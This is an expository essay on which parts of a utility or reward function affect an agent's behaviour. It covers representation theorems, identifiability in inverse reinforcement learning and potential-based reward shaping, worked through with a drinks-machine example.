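# Which parts of a specified objective change an agent's behaviour

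## What it means for part of an objective to change behaviour

An objective specification is whatever someone writes down to say what an agent should pursue. It can be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. It can also be a reward model (a learned function that scores a language model's responses and serves as its reward in training) or a document in ordinary prose. Most specifications contain details that don't affect the agent's behaviour. For example, doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change the choices of an agent that always takes the best option. Other edits, some much smaller, change everything it does. Decision theorists have studied this difference since the 1940s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical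 rewards, began studying it in the 1990s. They wanted to know which edits to a reward are safe, and how much of a reward an observer could reconstruct by watching an agent act.

Suppose an agent picks one drink from a machine. Its utility function gives coffee 10, tea 6 and water 0, and it picks the drink with the highest number, so it picks coffee. That choice depends only on coffee's number being the largest. The agent would still pick coffee if tea had 9.9 or −400, or if the three original numbers were all squared or raised by 100.

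Tea's utility of 6 starts to matter once the options include gambles. Suppose the coffee button breaks, and the machine offers an unmarked cup that holds coffee half the time and water the other half. An agent that maximises expected utility values the cup at 5, so it takes the tea. If tea were worth 4, it would take the cup. The three drinks are ranked the same way in both cases, so the choice depends on where tea's utility falls between the other two. Decision theory's representation theorems address how tightly choices of this kind fix a utility function.

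So we can't answer "does the 6 matter?" without a decision rule, a set of situations, and a standard for when two pieces of behaviour count as the same.

### Acting over time

Most of the exact results concern agents that act repeatedly, which are usually modelled with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function τ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a. An environment is an MDP without its reward function.

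A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards, from little weight on anything beyond the next step when γ is near 0 to almost equal weight on the distant future and the present when γ is near 1. J(π) is the expected return of policy π. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

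If the agent visits the drinks machine every morning, its problem is an MDP with one state and three actions. With γ = 0.9, a reward of r each morning has a discounted total of 10r. Always taking coffee is worth 100, always taking tea is worth 60, and tossing a coin each morning to choose between coffee and water is worth 50.

### Inert and decisive

Whether a change to a reward function affects behaviour depends on the decision rule, the set of environments and the standard for counting two behaviours as the same. Given these, a change is *inert* if the decision rule produces the same behaviour from the old and new reward functions in every environment in the set. It is *decisive* if the behaviour differs in at least one of them. A part of an objective is inert over a range of values when every change within that range is inert. For example, if an agent takes the best of the three drinks,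 tea's number is inert anywhere below 10.

**The decision rule.** Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, ran several rules on the same small problem, three possible endings of a Pac-Man game with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. They wanted to show that a tendency to keep options open does not require a perfect maximiser, but their set-up also separates the rules nicely. A maximiser takes the top option. A Boltzmann chooser takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(utility/T), where the temperature T sets how noisy it is. A satisficer picks at random among all options that reach a fixed threshold. Applied to the drinks, the rules disagree about nearly every edit:

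| Scores for coffee, tea, water | Maximiser | Boltzmann chooser, T = 1 | Satisficer, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 (original) | coffee | coffee 98%, tea 2% | coffee or tea, evenly |
| 10, 9, 0 | inert | decisive: coffee 73%, tea 27% | inert |
| 110, 106, 100 | inert | inert | decisive: all three, evenly |
| 5, 3, 0 | inert | decisive: coffee 88%, tea 12% | decisive: coffee only |

Adding a constant to every option's number is the edit that makes the satisficer choose water, unless someone also moves the threshold, even though it looks like the safest change. Turner and Tadepalli also include a minimiser, which takes the worst option. It would choose water, and changing tea's number would not affect that choice as long as the number stayed above 0.

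The definition is all-or-nothing, which can mislead. Under the original scores, the Boltzmann chooser takes water about once in 22,000 mornings. If water's score is cut to −50, the chooser will in practice never take water. The definition counts this change as decisive, even though nobody watching the machine would notice it.

**The set of environments.** Lowering the value of tea from 6 to −1 doesn't change what the maximiser does while the coffee button works, but when the button breaks, it switches from tea to water. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a similar example with mazes. An agent in a grid takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps a second square, y, has a smaller one, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. The two reward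 functions produce the same policy in the original maze. But if the walls are moved so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, an agent with the second reward function heads for y. The reward at y therefore changes behaviour over the set of two mazes, though not in the original maze alone.

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transitions and discount factor. If the reward depends only on the state, the only changes that never affect optimal behaviour are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. For example, subtracting 1 from each of the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), which creates the same incentives.

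Even the choice of units can change behaviour if the agent also receives rewards from elsewhere. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent maximises the sum of its own fixed reward and a task reward that varies between tasks. Two fixed rewards are then equivalent across all tasks only if they differ by a constant. In the drinks example, adding a bonus of 5 to tea makes the totals 10, 11 and 0, so the agent takes tea. Doubling the agent's own scores before adding the bonus makes the totals 20, 17 and 0, so it goes back to coffee.

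The cases that probably matter most in practice are those where a designer knows something about the environment but not everything. For example, someone designing a reward for a grid may not know where the walls are but can rule out teleportation. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) accounts for this partial knowledge with a list of the transitions that might be possible. It defines an added reward as optimality-preserving if adding it to any reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment compatible with the list.

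Whether a change to the objective changes behaviour depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Suppose tea's number rises from 6 to 10, the same as coffee's. An agent that breaks ties by pressing the leftmost button, which is coffee, still takes coffee, so its action has not changed. But the set of optimal policies has changed, because always taking tea is now optimal too, as is any mixture of coffee and tea. Suppose instead that tea's number falls from 6 to 4. The only optimal policy is still to take coffee every morning, but the ranking of all policies has changed, because always taking tea now scores 40 instead of 60, which is below the 50 for tossing a coin between coffee and water. Any change in tea's number, with the other two fixed, reverses the order of some pair of policies.

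Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way must have the same optimal policies, but two with the same optimal policies can rank other policies differently. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such pairs exist in every environment except those with a single state and just two actions.

A full ranking of policies leaves little of the reward function free, because policies can be mixed. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes the argument for language models, where a policy gives the probability of each response to each prompt. A policy that blends two others in some proportion earns the same blend of their expected rewards. If two reward functions rank every policy alike, a policy's expected reward under one must be an increasing function of its expected reward under the other. That function must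 preserve every blend, so it must be a straight line. The two rewards can therefore differ only by a positive multiple, the same for all prompts, plus an amount that may depend on the prompt but not on the response.

If an agent might fall short of the optimum, it seems worth specifying how its objective ranks policies that a perfect agent would never follow. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a four-by-three grid that has a goal in one square and a fire in another. A description of the task that gives only the optimal policy, reaching the goal as fast as possible, doesn't distinguish walking into the fire from standing still at the start. The paper proposes richer descriptions: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories.

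### The invariance partition

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, combine all of this in one definition. Let f be any function that takes a reward function and returns something computed from it, such as its set of optimal policies, its ranking of policies, or the data that a noisy agent would generate. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent under f when f(R₁) = f(R₂). This divides all reward functions into groups, called the *invariance partition* of f. A change to a reward function is inert if the new reward function is in the same group as the old one. The decision rule and the standard of sameness are both part of f. The set of environments is too, since f can return a list with one result for each environment.

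Here are five sets of scores, each in the order coffee, tea, water: (10, 6, 0), (20, 12, 0), (10, 4, 0), (10, 0, 6) and (6, 10, 0).

- If f returns the best drink, the first four fall together and (6, 10, 0) stands alone.
- If f returns the order of the drinks, (10, 0, 6) splits off as well.
- If f returns the ranking of all policies, only (10, 6, 0) and (20, 12, 0) are still together.

Going down the list, groups split and never merge, so each partition is a refinement of the one above it. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g, and say that f is no more ambiguous than g, when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

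This gives a test for whether information suffices for a task. Let f be the source of information and g the thing someone wants to compute. The source suffices exactly when f ≤ g, because then any rewards with the same f also have the same g. Knowing the order of the drinks is enough to pick the best one, but not to choose between tea and the unmarked cup, since (10, 6, 0) and (10, 4, 0) give the same order but different choices. Skalse and colleagues find the same problem with comparisons between pairs of trajectories, a data source used in practice. Error-free comparisons reveal only an order, which is not enough to guarantee an optimal policy in an environment that involves chance.

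It follows that nothing computed from f can restore a distinction that f has lost, and also that some sources are not comparable. For example, learning the best of three drinks does not reveal the worst, or vice versa, but knowing both gives the whole order, ignoring ties. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either had alone.

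Proofs now use the groups too. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that two ways of fitting a reward to demonstrations are the same optimisation problem. The correspondence is one-to-one only after the proof replaces single rewards with groups whose members differ by potential shaping. Potential shaping adds reward that cancels out along a trajectory, except for a term set by the starting state.

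### The best policy, the trained policy and the observer

People ask "would this change make a difference?" about three separate things, and the answers can come apart.

One thing that part of an objective can change is the best policy. Whether it does depends only on J, not on learning, and can be settled directly with the theorems about optimal policies.

Another is the policy that training produces, which depends on the reward function but also on where the learner starts and what it happens to try. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that a trained policy need not optimise its reward, because the reward adjusts the network during training but does not by itself determine what the network later does in new situations. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish two uses of a reward, which are defining the task and providing "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it.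 An edit can preserve the task but make it much harder to learn. For example, scores of 10, 9.99 and 9.98 put the drinks in the same order as before, but give a learner that improves by small steps almost no gradient to follow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that language models train slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the starting policy tends to produce, however accurately it ranks them. A more accurate reward model can therefore be less effective for training, and which reward model works best depends on the policy being trained.

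Part of an objective can also affect the best policy and the trained policy differently. If a fourth drink worth 1,000 is hidden behind a button that the learner never presses in training, adding it completely changes the best policy but leaves the trained one the same. If training never reaches coffee, the difference between tea's 6 and water's 0 determines what the agent drinks, even though it doesn't affect the best policy. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies when the learning algorithm might miss the optimum.

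Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and identifiability is how far unlimited data of a given kind would determine that function. If an observer sees the full set of optimal policies in a known environment, the parts of the objective they cannot recover are exactly those that are inert for the best policy, so this is the first problem in reverse. Someone who watches the maximiser take coffee every morning learns only that neither tea nor water scores higher. The agent could even be indifferent between drinks, because, as Amin and Singh point out, a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

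An agent that chooses less reliably can reveal more about its objective. The Boltzmann chooser takes coffee about 55 times as often as tea, and an observer can take the natural logarithm of 55 to recover the gap of 4 between their scores. But the observer has to know that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, and at what temperature. Someone who mistook the minimiser for a maximiser would wrongly conclude that water had the highest score.

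## What representation theorems leave undetermined

An agent that reliably takes its best option reveals less about its objective than a noisy one does, and decision theorists have worked out exactly how much it reveals. Their main tool is the representation theorem, which lists conditions on an agent's preferences and proves that any agent meeting them chooses as if it were maximising some function, whether or not it represents anything like that function internally. The theorem usually includes a uniqueness clause that describes all the other functions that fit the same preferences.

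The uniqueness clause of a representation theorem states which changes to the utility function leave the agent's behaviour the same. Any other change alters the ranking of at least one pair of options, and so changes what the agent chooses when it faces that pair.

Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, compares utility with ordinary measurement. Mohs's scale gives talc a hardness of 1 and topaz 8, which means only that topaz scratches talc, so any other numbers in the same order would do. A length scale allows fewer changes. We can turn inches into centimetres by multiplying by 2.54, but we can't add 7 to every length, because the number for two rods laid end to end would no longer be the sum of the numbers for each rod. The transformations a scale allows determine which of its features are meaningful. For utility, the allowed transformations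 depend on what the agent gets to choose between.

### Choosing between sure things

Suppose first that every option has a certain outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson give a theorem for a finite set of options. An agent's preferences are complete and transitive if and only if there is a function u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the agent likes A at least as much as B. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options. They are transitive if, whenever the agent likes C at least as much as B and B at least as much as A, it likes C at least as much as A.

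The uniqueness clause allows any strictly increasing transformation f of u. If f is strictly increasing, then f(u(A)) ≥ f(u(B)) exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), so the order stays the same, and so does any top-ranked option. Conversely, if u and v represent the same order, the rule that sends each u(A) to v(A) is strictly increasing.

In *Decision Theory*, Bradley (2014) extends this to countable sets and notes that it can fail for uncountable ones. For example, if two goods vary continuously and an agent prefers any extra amount of the first, however small, to any amount of the second, no utility function represents the agent's preferences. When an agent can't compare some options, Bradley uses a set of utility functions and counts one option as at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees.

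An order alone doesn't settle choices between gambles, as the example of tea and the unmarked cup showed. If the agent adds scores up, an order can also fail to settle choices that involve no chance. Suppose the agent at the drinks machine scores coffee, tea and water at 10, 6 and 0, and chooses drinks for two mornings at once. Two teas total 12, and a coffee and a water total 10, so it takes the teas. Squaring the totals doesn't change that choice (144 against 100), but squaring each drink's score before adding makes the agent take the coffee and the water (100 against 72). The clause about increasing transformations applies only to the number the agent finally compares, not to the scores added to produce it.

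Bradley states the theorem behind this. Suppose an option has at least three parts that matter, such as three mornings, and the agent's preferences about some parts never depend on what it gets in the others. Given some technical conditions, we can then write the option's utility as a sum with one term for each part. The terms are fixed, except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant to each. The return in an MDP is a sum of this kind. The condition on preferences excludes a taste for variety, though. For example, an agent that wants tea only on the day after coffee doesn't meet it.

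### When the probabilities are known

The central theorem on gambles comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. Their agent has preferences over lotteries, each of which gives a stated probability to each outcome, and a lottery can have other lotteries as prizes. Steele and Stefánsson list four axioms, which come to this:

- *Completeness* and *transitivity*, as before, but for lotteries.
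- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with a third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x). This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning the only other functions that work have the form au + b with a > 0. One number per outcome is then enough to encode preferences over uncountably many lotteries, as *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out.

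It's easy to see that these transformations are inert. Since the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1,

Σ p(x)(au(x) + b) = a Σ p(x)u(x) + b,

so every lottery's expected utility goes through the same increasing straight line, and the ranking survives.

The choice between a sure tea and the unmarked cup, an even gamble on coffee or water, shows how an affine change differs from another kind:

| Transformation | Coffee, tea, water | Sure tea | Unmarked cup | Choice |
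|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10, 6, 0 | 6 | 5 | tea |
| 3u + 7 | 37, 25, 7 | 25 | 22 | tea |
| u² | 100, 36, 0 | 36 | 50 | cup |

Squaring keeps the drinks in the same order but widens the gap between coffee and tea much more than the gap between tea and water, which makes the gamble attractive.

To see why nothing but an affine transformation works in general, take the best outcome s, the worst outcome r, and any outcome x between them. By continuity, some lottery with probability α of s and 1 − α of r is exactly as good as x. Then u(x) = αu(s) + (1 − α)u(r), which rearranges to

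(u(x) − u(r)) / (u(s) − u(r)) = α.

The agent's preferences determine α, whichever u we choose to represent them. Any other function v that represents the same preferences by expected utility must therefore give the same ratio for every x. Solving for v(x) gives v = au + b, with a = (v(s) − v(r)) / (u(s) − u(r)). The agent's choices thus determine ratios of utility differences. For tea the ratio is 6/10, and the agent is indifferent between tea and a cup with a 60% chance of holding coffee. Replacing u with 3u + 7 leaves the ratio at 18/30 = 0.6, but squaring u lowers it to 0.36.

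The longer proof in the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* uses the same approach, but the theorem as printed there is slightly too strong. It claims uniqueness among all functions that represent the preferences, while the proof assumes that the two functions it compares are linear in the probabilities. Uniqueness fails without that assumption, because cubing each lottery's expected utility preserves the ranking but produces numbers that are no longer expected utilities.

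Briggs gives an example in which a ratio of utility differences decides the choice. Someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, with a 60% chance of rain. Getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and walking free and dry 10, so taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If the utilities become 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home wins by 4.4 to 4. The difference in utility between getting wet and carrying the umbrella was 1/2 of the difference between getting wet and walking free and dry, and is now 1/3. Taking the umbrella is better only when this ratio is above 0.4, the chance of dry weather.

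The words "in general" matter because if coffee and water were the only two drinks, every increasing transformation would be inert, since any two numbers in the same order are an affine transformation of any other two. If the machine sold only the half-and-half cup, the choice between cup and tea would show only that tea's utility is above 5. Cups with other odds would narrow down tea's utility further, but only the full range of odds guarantees an exact figure for any agent.

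The axioms also exclude some preferences that many people have. In a version of Maurice Allais's problem discussed by Steele and Stefánsson, someone chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, and take the second. If nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both choices, so there is no group of equivalent functions to describe. One reply, which Bradley finds fairly persuasive, is that the outcomes are under-described, because ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret. This reply may save the axiom, but it makes it hard for an observer to know what the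 outcomes are.

### Probabilities the agent supplies

Options rarely come with stated probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. His agent chooses between acts, and an act gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. Suppose the unmarked cup holds coffee if the delivery van came this morning and water if it didn't, and nobody has told the agent the odds. We can offer the agent a choice between two bets, one that pays a prize if the van came and one that pays the same prize if it didn't. If it takes the first bet, it presumably thinks the van is more likely to have come than not.

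Savage used bets like this to define what it is for an agent to think one event likelier than another, and the definition works only if the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Its preferences over acts must be complete and transitive. When comparing two acts, it must ignore states in which they have the same outcome (the sure-thing principle). It must rank outcomes the same way in every state it considers possible, and which event it prefers to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Two more technical conditions are that the agent isn't indifferent between everything and that it can divide the states into events as improbable as we like. Bradley points out that Savage's set-up also assumes the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states.

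An agent that satisfies all these conditions maximises expected utility for exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. It seems that every part of the agent's beliefs affects its behaviour, and that any change in its probability for the van would reverse its choice between some pair of acts.

The uniqueness holds only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, however. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pressed the point that an agent's preferences can't establish this. Suppose Savage's theorem gives our agent probabilities of 0.5 that the van came and 0.5 that it didn't, with the usual utilities u. Now describe the agent differently. It gives the van a probability of 0.8, but cares less about drinks on days when the van comes, so its utilities are 0.625u on those days and 2.5u on the others. For an act that gives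 x if the van came and y if it didn't,

0.8 × 0.625u(x) + 0.2 × 2.5u(y) = 0.5u(x) + 0.5u(y).

Every act has the same value under both descriptions. The cup is worth 5, for example, and a sure tea 6. Under the first description, the agent thinks the van is as likely to have come as not. Under the second, it thinks a delivery is four times as likely as no delivery, but it cares four times as much about its drink on days without one. No bet on these states could distinguish the two descriptions, and both fit Savage's axioms, because the axioms concern only the agent's preferences, which are the same in both.

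Bradley shows that the ordering and sure-thing axioms, with the assumption about the range of acts, imply that the agent maximises a sum of utility functions, one for each state. We can then choose any positive probability for each state and divide that state's function by it, and the agent will still maximise expected utility. Bradley concludes that the choice of probabilities is arbitrary and that there is no reason to think they measure what the agent believes.

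One response is to describe outcomes so fully that their value can't vary with the state, but the agent then has to rank impossible acts. Bradley might prefer £100 to a case of wine, but not if inflation is high. If we redescribe the outcome as "£100 when inflation is low", the agent must rank acts that provide it in states where inflation is high. Life insurance has the same problem, because "the policy pays out and I am dead" can't happen in a state where I am alive. Robert Aumann made this objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that "a consequence is in the last analysis an experience", and that impossible acts do no more harm than construction lines in geometry. Bradley isn't persuaded, with good reason, because the value of an experience can also depend on the state. Even amusement is worth less to someone whose friend has just died.

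A better response is to collect more evidence. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement the agent's actual preferences with those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require the two to be consistent. We could ask our agent to suppose that the van is as likely to have come as not, and offer it a sure tea or a cup that holds coffee only if the van did not come. If its utilities are the same in both states, it would choose the tea, which has an expected utility of 6 against 5 for the cup. If it cares more about drinks on days without a delivery, it would choose the cup, which has an expected utility of 12.5 against 9.375 for the tea. This distinguishes the two descriptions, but the observer has to trust what the agent reports about a supposition, which is weaker evidence than a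 choice it actually makes.

### Ranking news instead of acts

Savage's agent has preferences over some very odd acts. Briggs mentions an objection from Luce and Suppes that if total bliss for everyone is an outcome, some act must produce it in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory that does without such acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms and theorems. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) relates the theory to the classical ones.

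Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "I get coffee" or "I get coffee or tea", by how much it would welcome the news that they were true. If A and B are incompatible, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by the probabilities the agent already gives them. The agent therefore never has to consider gambles with made-up odds, such as an arbitrary chance of getting coffee.

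*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) sets out the conditions. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. If the agent ranks A and B equally, it must rank "A or B" equally with them; otherwise "A or B" must rank between them. Preferences must also give a consistent test of equal probability. If the agent ranks A and B equally, and C differently, then "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good only if A and B are equally probable, so the result of this comparison must be the same whichever C we use. Finally, we must be able to divide every proposition into more specific ones without end.

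Under these conditions there is a probability measure μ and a second measure ν, which can be negative, such that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when ν(A)/μ(A) ≥ ν(B)/μ(B). That ratio is the utility U, so ν is just probability times utility. Another pair μ′, ν′ represents the same preferences if and only if

ν′ = aν + bμ and μ′ = cν + dμ

for some numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions, in which T is the proposition that is true whatever happens:

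- ad − bc > 0, which stops the ranking from turning upside down;
- cν(T) + d = 1, which keeps the total probability at 1;
- cν(A) + dμ(A) > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking, which keeps all probabilities positive.

Utility becomes U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d), a fractional linear transformation. If c = 0, the transformation is affine and the probabilities don't change; otherwise they change along with the utilities.

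Suppose the agent expects to get coffee tomorrow with probability 0.3, tea with 0.5 and water with 0.2. Its average utility is then 6. Subtracting 6 from everything, which is harmless, gives utilities of 4, 0 and −6. Now take a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.1 and d = 1:

| News | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.30 | 4 | 0.18 | 6.67 |
| coffee or tea | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 1.76 |
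| tea | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| coffee or water | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| tea or water | 0.70 | −1.71 | 0.82 | −1.46 |
| water | 0.20 | −6 | 0.32 | −3.75 |

The whole ranking is unchanged, but the agent originally thought coffee likelier than water, and under the new description it thinks water likelier than coffee. Tea's utility was 60% of the way from water's to coffee's, and is now 3.75/10.42, or 36%, of the way, as it was with the squared utilities. Squaring the utilities changed the agent's choice when the machine offered a cup with stated odds, but here it makes no difference to the agent's preferences, provided that its beliefs shift to compensate.

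The transformation does preserve the odds between propositions of equal utility, because it multiplies each proposition's probability by cU + d, which is the same for both. For example, tea and "coffee or water" are ranked equally, and they are equally probable on both descriptions.

The freedom disappears if utility has no upper or lower limit, because cU + d would then be negative somewhere for any c other than 0, leaving only affine transformations. Broome points out that it isn't clear what such unbounded preferences look like, except that nothing can be at the top or bottom of the ranking, and that Jeffrey's own test for them is hard to interpret. It would be rash to assume that a particular agent has them.

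In *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, Demski (2018) draws each proposition as an arrow with μ along one axis and ν along the other, which makes the new transformation a rotation. In his example, a traveller takes a left or a right path without knowing which of two worlds they are in. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (+0.5). If all four combinations of world and path are equally likely, the average value is 0.25 for left and −0.25 for right. After a rotation of 30 degrees, left is worth about 0.97 and right 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But going left is now evidence of being in the world with the swamp, because the probability of that world given left has risen from one half to about three quarters. Demski calls this counterintuitive,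 and some commenters on his post doubted that it was more than a mathematical trick. Still, the two descriptions are equally good to anyone who sees only the traveller's preferences.

In his 1997 dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory*, Bradley interprets the missing uniqueness as a formal statement of how far observed behaviour underdetermines what an agent believes and wants. The known ways to restore uniqueness all add information about the agent. Bradley adds the agent's attitudes to conditional propositions. Briggs reports that the philosopher James Joyce adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely than others. This yields a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

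### "It values X twice as much as Y"

Suppose coffee has utility 10, tea 5 and water 0, and someone concludes that the agent values coffee twice as much as tea. Adding 100 to every utility changes none of an expected-utility maximiser's choices, but it makes coffee's utility less than 5% higher than tea's. The "twice as much" claim therefore has no behavioural content until someone specifies what counts as zero.

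The claim that coffee is worth twice as much as tea becomes testable if water is the zero point. It then means that the step in utility from water to coffee is twice the step from water to tea, so the agent should be indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of coffee or water. A different baseline gives a different ratio for the same agent. If the baseline is no drink, with utility −10, the steps to coffee and tea are 20 and 15, so coffee is worth a third more than tea. Neither ratio is more correct, and either is incomplete without its baseline.

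"Twice as much" can also be a rate of exchange, meaning that the agent would give up one X for two Y but not for fewer. We can test this with sure bundles of goods, without gambles or probabilities, as long as the bundles are really on offer. The rate need not match the figure from gambles. An agent might swap one coffee for two teas and still refuse to give up one tea for an even chance of coffee or water.

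Bradley considers an agent that prefers a sure £50 to an even chance of £100 or nothing. Its utility function must therefore give the first £50 more utility than the second. The agent may value extra money less once it has some, or it may dislike risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected that expected utility theory can't distinguish these explanations. Defenders of the theory answer that nobody has explained what "value apart from risk" would mean, and Bradley thinks neither side has fully made its case. Until this is settled, it is safest to read a ratio of utility differences as a prediction about which gambles the agent will accept.

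Claims about strength of feeling need a unit as well as a zero point. Steele and Stefánsson imagine two people who rank holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff identically, including every lottery over them. One would be thrilled to go to Cardiff, while the other considers it the least bad of three poor options. Their choices don't reveal this difference, so "this agent cares more about Cardiff than that one does" depends on a convention for lining up the two scales. Comparing a maximiser with an earlier version of itself also requires such a convention, since doubling all its utilities doesn't change its behaviour.

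State-dependent utility makes it hard to establish from an agent's choices that it doesn't care about something. An agent that spends almost nothing on preventing fires may think fires very unlikely, or it may not much mind what happens to it if there is one. Its bets determine only the product of the probability it gives to a fire and the weight it puts on outcomes if one occurs. To separate the two, an observer needs other evidence about the agent's beliefs, or has to assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whether or not there is a fire.

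## Adding reward without changing the best policy

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner almost never reaches a distant goal by accident, so in their first experiments they also rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but didn't penalise it for driving away. According to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

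Adding reward to guide a learner is called reward shaping, a term from animal training. The bicycle's extra reward was larger on some steps than on others, so it wasn't a positive affine transformation, and utility theory doesn't guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged. For an agent that acts over time, many uneven additions still leave the best policy unchanged, and there is an exact test for which ones do.

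A task with three states is enough to reproduce the fault. From Start, the agent can only move to Middle. From Middle, it can go on to Goal, which pays 10 and ends the task, or back to Start, which pays nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to Goal is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from Start, and looping between Start and Middle forever is worth 0. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step from Start to Middle. Finishing is now worth 3 + 9 = 12. An agent that loops gets the bonus on every second step, which comes to

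3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3 / 0.19 ≈ 15.8,

so the best policy is never to finish. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a robot footballer with an extra reward for getting the ball, which touches the ball over and over and never tries to score.

### Charging for departure

The remedy is to take back, when the agent leaves a state, what it received for getting there. Give each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and add to the reward for going from s to s′

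F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition does not change the optimal policies, whatever the original reward and transition probabilities. According to the online notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method. He also described changes to the transition probabilities that preserve the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues added the converse, that no other addition preserves the optimal policies in every case.

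The safe half has a short proof. Along any trajectory, the first N steps add

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

to the return. The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows. The new return is therefore G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so the expected return of every policy falls by the same amount.

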